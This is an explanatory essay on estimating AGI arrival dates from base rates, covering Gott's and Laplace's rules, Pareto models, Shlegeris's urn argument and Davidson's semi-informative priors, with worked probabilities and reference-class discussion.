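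The calculation is Gott's with a different clock. If the total number of observers so far doubles every d years, the chance of no AGI within t years is 2^(−t/d). *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival* carried it out with the volume of AI research in place of observers. Counting calendar years from 1950, the post gave an even chance of AI by 2080. With research doubling every five years, it gave an even chance by 2020 and 95% within 15 to 20 years. (On the post's own assumptions, 95% takes nearly 22 years.)

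With the changed clock, the hazard rate no longer falls over time, which was the feature that made Gott's rule resemble Laplace's. Each doubling takes the same number of years, so the first 65 years of failure make no difference to the next five. For a five-year doubling time, the chance of AGI is about 13% in any year and 75% in any ten years. The assumptions of 2015 gave a 22% chance that AGI would not have arrived by the end of 2026. That is low enough to count somewhat against those assumptions, but not nearly low enough to refute them.

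The answer also depends on who counts as an observer. The 2015 post's author did no research on AI and conceded that researchers and observers are different groups. The numbers of people who research AI, forecast it or wonder about it have grown at different rates. Counting everybody alive in each year since 1956 gives a roughly 18% chance of AGI within ten years, compared with 12.5% when counting calendar years and 75% when counting a group that doubles every five years. *The Meta-LessWrong Doomsday Argument (MLWDA) predicts long AI timelines*, a parody, applies the method to people who discuss such arguments. It jokingly attributes the agreement between its date of 2041 and another writer's 2043 to divine benevolence.

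The philosopher John Leslie developed a more careful form of the argument from observers for human extinction, which starts with a prior and updates it on the observer's position. In Bostrom's illustration, a person gives a 5% probability to 200 billion humans ever living and 95% to 200 trillion. About 60 billion had been born when he wrote. Being among the first 60 billion is a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion, which raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to about 98%. A forecaster could apply the same update to the number of people who will ever wonder about AGI before it arrives, which would favour an early date.

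But the cancellation that Caves found also applies here. Suppose that either one million or ten million people will wonder about AGI before it arrives. A person who might have had no interest in AI, or might have lived in 1850, is ten times as likely to belong to the group if it has ten million members. If she does belong, however, she is ten times less likely to be any particular early member. The two factors cancel, so she learns nothing about the total from her place in the sequence. They would not cancel if she could not have been outside the process, a condition Bostrom calls the "no-outsider requirement". A forecaster of AGI seems unable to meet it, since most people who have ever lived died before AI research began.

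The growth of the field may still bring AGI closer, because more researchers do more work in a year and so have more chances to succeed. The size of this effect depends on how much each additional researcher contributes, which a forecaster can investigate directly, and not on who is observing the field.

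## The first estimates for AI, 2013 to 2020

*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) was an early attempt to apply this reasoning to AI. Benja Fallenstein was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, and Alex Mennen was a student at the University of California, Berkeley. They forecast when researchers would have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needs, rather than when AGI would arrive. In a passage quoted in MIRI's announcement of the work, *New Paper* (2013), they compared this to predicting when an aircraft will start taxiing to the runway rather than when it will take off.

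Taxiing normally comes before take-off, so AGI by a given date is no more likely than taxiing by that date, unless AGI arrives before anyone has seen the way to it. Taxiing is also harder to observe than AGI. Everyone could agree in 2013 that nobody had built AGI, but whether researchers can see a clear path to it is a matter of judgement, and those who think they can may be wrong.

### The Pareto distribution

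The paper argues for a Pareto distribution over the time until taxiing. This distribution has two parameters, a minimum m and an exponent α. The chance that the quantity exceeds x, for any x above the minimum, is (m/x)^α. Davidson explains that the minimum in this case is the time T that people have already spent without success. So:

chance of waiting at least t more years = (T/(T + t))^α

An exponent of 1 gives Gott's formula. A larger exponent makes an early end more likely. The chance that the wait ends before its present length doubles is 1 − 2^(−α), which is 29% for an exponent of 1/2, 50% for 1 and 75% for 2. For any exponent, the hazard rate, α/T, falls as the years pass.

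Fallenstein and Mennen justify this choice by dimensional analysis, by a connection with stable distributions, and by Laplace's rule.

Dimensional analysis is a way to find what form a formula can take from the units of its quantities. If the elapsed time T is the only length of time that a forecaster knows to be relevant, the chance of waiting t more years can depend only on the ratio t/T, because a probability has no units. The chance of success in the next twenty years after twenty years of failure must then equal the chance of success in the next thirty years after thirty years of failure. Davidson calls this property scale invariance.

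If the property holds however long the wait has lasted, the wait must follow a Pareto distribution. Let g(c) be the chance that a wait that has reached some length goes on to reach c times that length. A wait that grows sixfold must first double and then triple, so g(6) = g(2) × g(3), and the same is true for any other pair of factors. The only decreasing functions that satisfy this rule have the form c^(−α).

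The argument gives no value for the exponent α, because α has no units to constrain it. It also assumes that no other length of time matters, but a forecaster who knows how long comparable projects took, or how quickly computing power doubles, has another length of time to consider.

The argument from stable distributions is about sums. A distribution is stable if the sum of several independent draws from it has the same distribution as a single draw, apart from a change of scale and position. The bell curve is the best-known example. The others have Pareto tails, so the probability of very large values falls off as a power of their size. When the distribution of a sum of many independent quantities of the same kind settles into a fixed shape, that shape is stable.

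This bears on AI if the path to a clear view of AGI has many steps and the wait is the sum of the times they take. The total tends towards a bell curve if the steps vary only moderately in length, but it can have a Pareto tail if a few steps can take enormously longer than the rest. One bottleneck may then account for much of the wait. So the argument helps a forecaster only if she has a reason to expect such bottlenecks, and even then it supports the Pareto shape only for long waits. Waiting times are positive, and a stable distribution confined to positive numbers has an exponent below 1, which implies longer waits than Gott's rule does.

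The argument from Laplace's rule starts with a constant but unknown hazard rate λ. Equal weight on equal intervals of λ gives an exponent of 1, as in the derivation of Gott's formula. If the forecaster instead gives each value of λ a weight proportional to λ^(α−1), the same steps lead to the general case:

∫₀^∞ [T^α × λ^(α−1) × e^(−λT) / Γ(α)] × e^(−λt) dλ = (T/(T + t))^α

Γ(α) is the gamma function, which makes the weights add up to 1. The exponent acts as the number of imagined successes, so 1 corresponds to Laplace's prior and 1/2 to the Jeffreys prior. Davidson, who worked with separate trials, checked this correspondence by simulation. For Laplace's rule with a 1956 start, he found the Pareto curve to be a very good approximation after 14 failures and almost indistinguishable from the rule's own curve after 64.

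This last argument gives the exponent a meaning that a forecaster can think about, but it brings back the old dispute over priors. The exponent has a large effect on the forecast. The table below shows the forecasts for 2013 if the count starts in 1956, 57 years earlier.

| Exponent | Taxiing within 30 years | Taxiing between 40 and 90 years on | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.1% | 19.5% | 24 years |
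| 1 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 57 years |
| 1/2 | 19.1% | 14.4% | 171 years |
| 1/3 | 13.1% | 10.8% | 399 years |

An AI-generated abstract of Fallenstein and Mennen's paper puts the chance of taxiing at 13% within 30 years and at 20% between 40 and 90 years out. The two figures can't come from the same Pareto curve, because a 13% chance in the first 30 years leaves at most about 17% for the later period, whatever the start date. With a 1956 start, an exponent of 1 gives the 20%, but the 13% requires an exponent of about 1/3. The median wait is 57 years with an exponent of 1 and 399 years with an exponent of 1/3. The abstract may give the wrong period for the 13%, since an exponent of 1 gives a 13% chance within eight and a half years. According to the abstract, Fallenstein and Mennen also stressed how weak their evidence was.

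### Why the shape matters for planning

The paper's practical conclusion depends less on these figures. According to MIRI, the conclusion is that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median.

For example, the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 and a median wait of 57 years gives a 15% chance of taxiing within ten years, while a bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives less than 1%. A safety project that needs 30 years to produce results would have a 34% chance of being overtaken under the Pareto distribution and about 9% under the bell curve. Both forecasts put half of the probability before year 57, but the Pareto distribution puts much more of that half in the first few years, when its hazard rate is highest.

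However, the comparison holds the median fixed, and changing the exponent changes the median. With an exponent of 1/3, the median is 399 years away and the chance of taxiing within ten years is only 5%. That is still higher than a bell curve with the same median would normally give, but it is a weaker reason to hurry.

Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen with a further argument against the bell curve. A bell curve's tails fall off so fast that the longer success is delayed, the more likely it looks in the next year. In the example above, the chance of success in the next year is 4% after 57 more years of waiting, about 12% after 100 and 22% after 150. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to grow more confident of success every year after 500 years of sustained failure. A rising chance makes sense for someone who knows that the search must end, like the person looking through ten drawers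 for a key, but AI research has no known point by which it must succeed.

### Shlegeris's urn

In January 2020 Buck Shlegeris, who worked on AI safety, applied Laplace's rule to AGI itself. He was telling Stanford's effective altruism club, a student group interested in how to do the most good, which arguments had persuaded him to do this work. One was that AGI could plausibly arrive in less than fifty years. He doubted that his research could influence anything further away, and said he would rethink his plans if he learned that AGI was more than fifty years away.

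He defined AGI as a system that can do all the kinds of intellectual work humans do. Unlike Davidson's definition, this one sets no limit on cost, but Shlegeris pointed out that such a system would hardly change the world if it cost $500,000 an hour to run.

He asked his audience to imagine that God draws a ball from an urn each year that people try to build AGI. A white ball means they succeed, and a black ball means they fail. Nobody knows the proportion of white balls, so he put a uniform prior on it. The first black ball rules out an urn with only white balls, but it is no evidence against an urn with only black balls.

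If 60 years of attempts have failed, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 62 chance of AGI in the next year. Shlegeris put the chance within fifty years at around 40%, although the exact formula gives 50/111, or 45%. He counted from 1960, which he took to be the date of the first AI conference. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 makes it 64 years of failure, which gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 43% within fifty years.

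Shlegeris said the calculation was not the best argument in the world but had at least some connection to the subject. When a listener asked why he gave it any weight, he guessed that fewer than ten arguments were as simple and as good. Another listener questioned treating each year as one trial, and Shlegeris himself raised the case of people who had spent thousands of years trying to summon demons.

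His own probability of AGI within fifty years was higher, at about 70%. That is equivalent to a constant yearly chance of 2.4%, compared with the rule's 1.6% for the next year. He thought AGI might need good machine learning and many clever people who had decided at eighteen to work on it, and he guessed that ten times as many were making that choice as a decade earlier. In the argument he preferred, he still used Laplace's rule but treated each of these recruits, rather than each year, as a trial. He also tried counting years of researchers' work.

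### Whether the rule limits bad forecasts

Shlegeris gave his main defence of the rule when a listener asked why he was not more worried about nuclear war. He said that Laplace's rule at least limits how foolish a careless forecaster can be. His example was someone who gives a 50% chance to a nuclear war with China within three years. To apply the rule, that person has to ask whether the next three years really differ so much from every other three-year period since nuclear weapons were invented. If that record is 80 years long, as Shlegeris assumed, the rule gives a probability of 3/84, or under 4%.

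A listener objected that the rule does not strictly constrain a forecast, because a forecaster can reach any answer by choosing a suitable prior. The listener said the rule might help someone who can justify a uniform prior, but that a uniform prior can also lead to foolish conclusions. Shlegeris replied that people who reason this way seem to do better in practice.

The listener was right about the mathematics. A forecaster in 2020 who wanted a 50% chance of AGI in the next year could get exactly that, after 60 real failures, by starting with a beta distribution with 61 imagined successes and one imagined failure. But anyone who saw this prior written down would reject it, because it gives a 98% chance of success in the first year and a chance of less than 1 in 10³⁴ of the sixty failures that followed.

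This means part of Shlegeris's defence still holds. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent foolish forecasts, but when a forecaster has to state her prior, other people can criticise what else it implies. If she starts from the uniform prior by habit, she also can't pick a prior to get the answer she wants. She can still depart from the result, as Shlegeris did when he went from about 40% to 70%, but she then has to say what she knows that the count of years leaves out.

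However, the check only catches large errors, such as a forecast of 50% where the record suggests 4%. A forecaster can't use it to choose between the 45% that Laplace's prior gives for AGI within fifty years of 2020 and the 26% that the Jeffreys prior gives. It can also mislead when conditions have changed, because a forecaster with good evidence of an approaching war would be wrong to fall back on 4%. Shlegeris offered only an impression that people who use the rule forecast better. Their track records could test whether it helps to start from past frequencies, but not whether the uniform prior in particular helps.

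Fallenstein and Mennen claimed more for the method than Shlegeris did, despite their warning about weak evidence. They argued that the probability should have a particular shape and drew advice about priorities from it, whereas Shlegeris wanted a rough figure to consider alongside other arguments. They also applied the method to a different event, which exposes a difficulty for both. By 2013 researchers had gone 57 years without AGI and, on Fallenstein and Mennen's view, without a clear path to it. With the same start date and prior, the rule must give AGI and a clear path to it the same probability by every future date.

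But if a clear path to AGI comes before AGI, the two can have the same probability by every date only if no time ever passes between them. Davidson lists a similar weakness in his own version of the method, which may give the same results for slightly easier or harder definitions of AGI. To predict that a clear path will come sooner than AGI, a forecaster has to give the two events different priors and base the difference on what she knows about research, since the record of failures is the same for both.

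## Davidson's objection of 2021: the rule expects success too soon

Most of Davidson's 2021 study is about how to choose a prior for AGI. He begins with Laplace's rule, argues that it implies absurd beliefs about 1956, and changes the part of the rule that produces them.

After 64 years without AGI up to the end of 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 65/81 chance, or about 80%, that the next 16 years also pass without it. Davidson's 20% chance of AGI by 2036 is the remainder.

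### A 50% chance in the first year

Applied in 1956, when there were no failures to count, the same rule gives a 1/2 chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 10/11 chance, or 91%, within the first ten years. Davidson's main objection is that these chances were too high, because people already knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The rule also gave only a 1/65 chance, or 1.5%, of the 64 years without AGI that followed.

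Davidson later pointed to the same fault in other uses of the rule. Once the Soviet Union as well as the United States had nuclear weapons, the rule would have made a nuclear war in 1950 as likely as not. In 2003, it would have given a 50% chance that the Gherkin, then a new London skyscraper, would collapse within a year.

The failures since 1956 have only partly corrected this early optimism. Under Laplace's rule, they are the forecaster's only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. Someone who also knew in 1956 that one year's work was unlikely to be enough has another reason, so her estimate should be lower. If she gave the first year a 1 in 300 chance, the rule's estimate was 150 times hers at the start and still 5.5 times hers after 64 failures.

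This argument assumes that both forecasters learn from failures at the same rate. The Jeffreys prior also gives the first year a 50% chance of success, but after 64 failures its estimate is 1 in 130, about half of Laplace's. A forecaster who imagined 0.18 of a success and 0.18 of a failure would start at 50% and fall to about 1 in 360. However, her prior would put about 70% of the probability on values of p below 0.1 or above 0.9, and few people in 1956 had grounds for such a divided view.

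### The four inputs

Davidson keeps the beta distribution but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. In his version of Laplace's rule, the start date is 1956, a trial is a calendar year, the number of virtual successes is 1, and the first-trial probability is 1/2. When the forecaster bases the inputs on common sense and the record of comparable projects, Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior.

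Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes. The virtual successes make up one Nth of the virtual observations, so there are vN virtual observations in total. Each real failure adds one observation and no success. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore:

v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

The estimate stays close to its starting value while n/v is small compared with N. Once n/v is much larger than N, the estimate depends mostly on the failures and hardly at all on the starting value.

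Davidson's central choice is v = 1 and N = 300, a figure he based on several kinds of past project. This amounts to one imagined success and 299 imagined failures. After 64 real failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364. The chance of failure in all 16 years to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, about a fifth of the figure from Laplace's rule. Davidson's overall estimate was about 8%, because he also counted researchers and computing power. With 70 failures and ten years to go, the same inputs give 2.6%, compared with 12.3% for Laplace's rule.

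Epoch AI's guide gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4%, or 1/25, would give a 15% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson later published a shorter formula, 1/(n + M + 2), and described 1/M as the chance of success in the first year. But with no failures, that formula gives 1/(M + 2). His description fits 1/(n + M), which is the formula above with v = 1 and M in place of N.

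When v is 1, imagined failures count the same as real ones. A forecaster who starts at 1/300 and sees 64 failures ends up with the same beliefs as one who starts at 1/364 and sees none, or one who applies Laplace's plain rule to 362 failures, as if AI research had begun in 1658. Choosing 1/300 because the problem looked hard is therefore equivalent to adding three centuries of failure to the record.

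Davidson's objection removes the rule's support for a probability of 1/66 in 2021, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. A forecaster could ignore the past, choose 1/66 as her first-trial probability for 2021, and make the same forecasts as Laplace's rule for every later year. She would need some other reason for choosing 1/66, but she would hold no absurd beliefs about 1956.

### How far 64 failures lower the estimate

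The Open Philanthropy study gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for a range of first-trial probabilities, assuming one virtual success and a 1956 start. The table below adds a middle column showing the chance of AGI within 16 years that each prior gave before any trial had failed.

| First-trial probability | AGI within 16 years, before any failures | AGI within 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
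| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.53% | 0.52% |

Davidson thinks a first-trial probability above 1/50 or below 1/3,000 would be hard to justify. Even within those limits, the forecast for 2036 varies by a factor of more than 20, and he found no other input that affects it as much.

The failures have a large effect on Laplace's forecast and almost none on the forecasts in the last two rows. Davidson explains this with the example of a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If she began by giving each day a 1/2 chance of rain, her estimate falls to 1/12. If she began at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because she already expected ten dry days. With one virtual success, N failures halve a first estimate of 1/N, so an estimate of 1/300 takes 300 years of failure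 to halve.

When the first-trial probability is low, the start date and the number of virtual successes matter little, because the failures barely change the forecast. The start date determines how many failures there are, and the number of virtual successes determines how much each one counts.

### The effect of virtual successes

The number of virtual successes reflects how sure a forecaster was, before work began, about the difficulty of AGI. If she had many similar projects to go by, she should use a high number, and failures will then move her estimate slowly. If the comparisons were loose and pointed in different directions, she should use a low one. The Open Philanthropy study gives these chances of AGI by 2036, again with a 1956 start:

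| First-trial probability | 0.1 virtual successes | 0.5 virtual successes | 1 virtual success | 2 virtual successes | 10 virtual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 2.0% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 11% | 14% |
| 1/300 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.93% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Davidson prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. He chooses this range mainly by asking how far a first estimate of 1/100 should fall after a run of failures. With 0.1 virtual successes, 50 failures reduce it to 1/600, which he finds far too large a drop because 50 failures in a row are unsurprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. With 10 virtual successes, 100 failures reduce it only to 1/110, which he finds too small a drop because a run of 100 failures had only about a 37% chance. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/150 after 50 failures and 1/200 after 100, which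 seems most reasonable to him.

These are intuitions, and Davidson expects readers to differ somewhat. The larger drop would make sense for someone who knew in advance that AGI would be either very easy or very hard, but he doesn't think anyone knew that.

A forecaster who reduces the number of virtual successes may also want to raise the first-trial probability. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/100 puts the chance of AGI in the first century of research near 50%. With half a virtual success, she needs a first-trial probability close to 1/50 to keep it there. Her forecast for 2036 then falls from 8.9% to 8.0%, whereas it would fall to 6.4% if she left the first-trial probability at 1/100.

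The number of virtual successes matters more over longer periods. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, reducing the number of virtual successes from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%. After a very long run of n failures, the estimate is close to v/n, where v is the number of virtual successes, and the first-trial probability hardly matters.

### Start dates from 5000 BC to 2000

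The start date is open to argument in both directions. Davidson considers 2000 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable at about that time. He considers 1650 because philosophers were then starting to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. The case for 5000 BC is that people have tried to automate parts of their work for as long as societies have existed. With one virtual success, the chances of AGI by 2036 are:

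| First-trial probability | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

Moving the start from 2000 back to 1650 cuts the forecast by four fifths in the first row and by about a fifth in the last. The forecasts are highest when the first-trial probability is high and the start is late, because there are then few failures to lower the estimate.

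The figures for a 5000 BC start give a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year since 1956. Davidson therefore gives less weight to early years. He tries weighting them by world population, by economic growth, and by technological progress, which he measures by the growth of French income per person. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 168, 220 or 139 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.7% to 3.1%, not far below the 4.2% for a 1956 start.

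### Whether a long failure makes AGI unlikely soon

Davidson concludes that researchers' long failure to build AGI is only weak evidence against its arriving soon, although people sometimes argue that it shows AGI can't be close. The failures do rule out great confidence in an early date. With a 1956 start and one virtual success, even a forecaster who gave the first trial a 50% chance of success can't go above 20% for AGI by 2036. But a forecast below 5% requires a first-trial probability under about 1/240, which means expecting, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take centuries.

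The conclusion depends on the number of virtual successes. With 0.1 of a virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI within 16 years falls from 9.4% before any failures to 2.0% after 64 failures. For someone with that prior, the failures are strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. Davidson also notes that a low forecast could rest on evidence his method leaves out, such as a measure of how far AI systems are from AGI and how fast they are closing the gap.

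The failures can also help a forecaster who is unsure which prior to use. Open Philanthropy's study recommends giving each prior an initial weight and updating the weights according to how well each prior predicted the record. For example, she might start with equal weights on Laplace's prior and on one with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The probability of 64 failures is 1.5% under Laplace's prior and 82% under the other. After those failures, the weight on Laplace's prior falls from 50% to about 2%, and her forecast for 2036 is 4.5%.

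So the record of 64 failures is strong evidence against a first-trial probability of 1/2, but much weaker evidence for choosing among the lower values. The failures had a 98% chance under a first-trial probability of 1/3,000 and an 82% chance under 1/300. Those chances differ by a factor of only 1.2, although the two values lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of eight.

The possibility that AGI will never arrive gives another reason to avoid a high first-trial probability. Suppose a forecaster initially gives "never" a 20% chance. After 64 failures, that chance rises to 94% if the rest of her probability follows Laplace's rule, to 52% if she uses a first-trial probability of 1/20 instead, and only to 23% if she uses 1/300. Davidson considers the large increases implausible and takes them as a strong reason to stay below 1/20. At 1/300, allowing for "never" lowers the forecast for 2036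 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

### When the plain rule is good enough

With one virtual success, Laplace's estimate exceeds the corrected one by a factor of (N + n)/(2 + n). For N = 300, this factor is 5.5 after 64 failures and 1.1 after 3,000. The plain rule is therefore acceptable when the number of failures is much larger than N, and the length of the run is the main reason to expect it to continue. Davidson later gave Christianity as a plausible example, because the main reason to expect it to last a long time is that it has already lasted 2,000 years.

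AI research doesn't meet this condition. After 64 failures, the plain rule's estimate of next year's chance of success is 1.7 times too high even if the right first-trial probability is 1/50, the highest that Davidson finds defensible.

Davidson also distrusts the shortcut that something that has lasted Y years will last about Y more. If a building has stood for a month, nobody should expect it to come down a month later, because most buildings last much longer than that. He adds that using half a virtual success would change the expected wait to about 2Y years. That figure is one divided by the yearly chance, and the median wait is longer, at about 3Y.

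### Objections to the framework

The reviewers of the full study included the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern. One academic reviewer thought the final estimate was as reasonable as any other but would not have bet money on it. The reviewer mainly objected that a single probability doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. For example, a forecaster would give heads a probability of 1/2 whether she knew the coin was fair or knew nothing about it.

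The reviewer preferred to keep several forecasts, each with a weight, and to choose the action with the smallest weighted regret in the worst case. Regret means how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative. Davidson replied with an example in which five forecasts have equal weight and only one has AGI arriving soon. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. The average value of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1, so a person who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But the worst-case regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so a person who minimises it does invest. Someone who decides this way needs to know which higher forecasts remain plausible, not just an average forecast such as 4.2%.

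The reviewer also doubted that the method could account for changing conditions. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, the forecaster has to recalculate the inputs after each one. Conditions could also change if a government turned against AI research, or if one country attacked another to stop it from building AGI first.

Davidson had modelled one form of this problem by dividing AGI into independent parts, all of which researchers must complete. He fixed the chance of AGI within the first century of research at 25%. Adding parts then makes success less likely in the early decades and more likely later, so the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one part to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

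These models assume nothing about how many parts are still missing, and knowing the number would change the forecast sharply. With Laplace's first-trial probability and 64 years of failure on each missing part, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one part is missing, 4% if two are, and 0.8% if three are. The steep fall depends on the parts being independent, so that success with one is no evidence of how hard the others are. Still, it shows that even rough knowledge of the remaining work could easily matter more than the count of years.

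As Davidson acknowledges, the framework also can't assign a high probability to success by a given date without making early success very likely, because its distributions have long tails. With one virtual success, a forecaster who was 90% sure in 1956 that AGI would arrive within a century would also have had to give it an even chance of arriving in the first 11 years.

*Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) raises a presentation problem in less than ideal mathematical papers, where readers have to dig for assumptions scattered throughout the text. Davidson's 2021 study lists its four inputs in the opening summary, but much of the reasoning behind the first-trial probability is in separate documents.

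A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide rejected the first-trial probability as an input, doubting that a "first trial" is clearly defined, that it has a sensible probability, or that it has any bearing on later trials. A forecaster can avoid part of this objection by choosing the median wait instead. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of AGI within 299 years. Davidson likewise argues that the resulting distribution over the total wait can stand on its own, even if research isn't literally a series of trials. But the forecaster still has to look at how long comparable projects took to justify choosing 299 years over 99 or 2,999.

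## Which past projects AI should be compared with

For a forecaster who gives up the uniform prior, the obvious source for a first-trial probability is the record of similar projects. But AGI can be classed as an ambitious technology, a hard problem in computer science, an old human dream or a possible upheaval in the economy, and each of these groups has a different record.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A forty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to three groups with different death rates, so an insurer's estimate of his chance of dying this year depends on which group it uses. The insurer could look only at people who belong to all three groups, but would then have few records. Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*.

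The reference class problem is usually seen as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within some class. The philosopher Alan Hájek, who reviewed Davidson's study, argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that other accounts of probability have their own versions of it. In his view, the accounts that avoid it put so few limits on probabilities that they offer no guidance. The principle of indifference doesn't avoid it, because its answer depends on how a person divides up the possibilities, as with the uniform priors on p and p². So a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule has also classified AGI, by grouping it with all the other events about which she claims to know nothing.

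Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if every probability is conditional on something. The chance of AGI given that it is an ambitious technology and its chance given that it is a hard puzzle are then separate quantities, so they can differ without contradiction. He concedes that a person still has to decide which one to act on.

The choice of comparison projects largely determines the forecast for AGI, because the record of AI research is too weak as evidence to make up for a poor choice. As the comparison of 1/300 with 1/3,000 showed, 64 failures are almost as likely under one low first-trial probability as under another.

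Davidson recommends listing several reference classes, deriving a limit or an estimate from each, and weighting the results by relevance. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success within the first t years is t/(N − 1 + t), so we can convert a success rate over any period into a value of N. In his invented example, researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, which gives N = 61. His actual estimate uses four classes, which he chose because he could get a somewhat meaningful figure from each, not because they were the most relevant. He considers all four arguments fairly weak.

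### Ambitious technologies that a research field is pursuing

Davidson gives most weight to technologies that are ambitious but feasible and that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. His supporting document, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, gives these examples of what research has achieved:

| Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First commercial steam engine, 1712 | Steam supplies 80% of US power, 1860 | 148 |
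| Lavoisier's list of chemical elements, 1789 | Mendeleev's periodic table, 1871 | 82 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain begins, 1880 | Electrification complete, 1960 | 80 |
| First solar panel, 1881 | Solar supplies 2.6% of the world's electricity, 2017 | 136 |
| Electrons and quanta unknown, 1895 | Standard model of particle physics, 1970 | 75 |
| Folk remedies for infections, 1900 | Most of today's classes of antibiotic in use, 1962 | 62 |
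| No powered flight, 1900 | Moon landing and jumbo jet, 1969 | 69 |
| Role of DNA unknown, 1927 | Relationship of DNA, RNA and proteins understood, 1957 | 30 |
| Role of DNA unknown, 1927 | Rapid DNA sequencing and gene editing, 2020 | 93 |
| Strong nuclear force unknown, 1930 | Atom bomb, 1945 | 15 |
| First general-purpose digital computer, 1945 | Three billion people online, 2015 | 70 |

The median is 75 years and the mean is 78. If AGI takes about as long, the first-trial probability should be between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson's optimistic estimate is 1/50, for someone who thinks AGI resembles the quicker examples.

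In four of the rows (steam, electrification, solar power and computing), the technology already existed at the start, and the years measure how long it took to spread. Without these rows, the median falls only to 69 years and the mean only to 61.

The start dates are a bigger problem. Physicists in 1895 were not trying to write down the standard model, and nobody in 1930 had a project to build an atom bomb. These dates mark times when people lacked some piece of knowledge, whereas the count for AI starts with a workshop where researchers announced their goal. The list shows how much science can change in a lifetime, but it is much weaker evidence of how long a field takes to reach a goal it has set, which is what a forecaster of AGI needs to know.

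The list also contains only successes, so Davidson divides his estimate by three. His other reasons for caution are that AGI may be harder than anything on the list, that it may require thousands of specialised systems and several separate breakthroughs, and that goals set in advance may succeed less often than open exploration. His conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of work.

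A factor of this size allows for roughly two failed projects for every success, if each failure lasted a century. The 11 successes took 860 years in total, so bringing the rate down to one success per 300 years of work would take another 2,440 years of work without success, or about 24 such failures. With ten such failures for every success, the rate would be about one success per 1,080 years of work. Unfinished projects belong in this count too. Physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s, and every year without a working power station adds to the total years but not to the successes.

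Davidson argues that AGI is more like the successes than the failures, because researchers would have abandoned a hopeless goal and because experts consider AGI feasible. Neither point is strong. Alchemists pursued a hopeless goal for centuries, and AI researchers had a reason to continue even if AGI was out of reach, since their work led to other useful products. The expert surveys that Davidson cites date from 2017 and 2020, so they can't inform a prior meant to describe what was reasonable in 1956.

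A better test would use a list that somebody drew up before the results were known. Davidson suggests collecting technologies that people predicted between about 1850 and 1920 and that seemed wildly ambitious then, then counting how many now exist. Until someone does this, the ratio of failures to successes is a guess.

He also uses this class to set a lower limit on the first-trial probability. Given what science has achieved, he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of AGI below 3% for the first century of effort, or below 1% for the first 30 years. Either limit implies a first-trial probability of at least 1/3,000, and he thinks the true value is probably above 1/1,000. He bases these limits on his sense of what is reasonable rather than on a count.

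### Technologies under development now

AI is one of many fields with a grand goal. A forecaster who gave each of them the same first-trial probability as AGI might predict too many world-changing inventions. Davidson uses this concern to set an upper limit on the first-trial probability. He supposes that research fields in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and that he expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years, which gives each less than a 5% chance on average. From this he derives a first-trial probability below 1/100, or below 1/300 if he expects fewer than 0.25 to arrive.

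The limits make sense if the other fields have records like AI's. After 64 failures, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 5.8% chance of success in the next ten years, so ten such projects would produce 0.58 successes on average. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the average would be 0.27.

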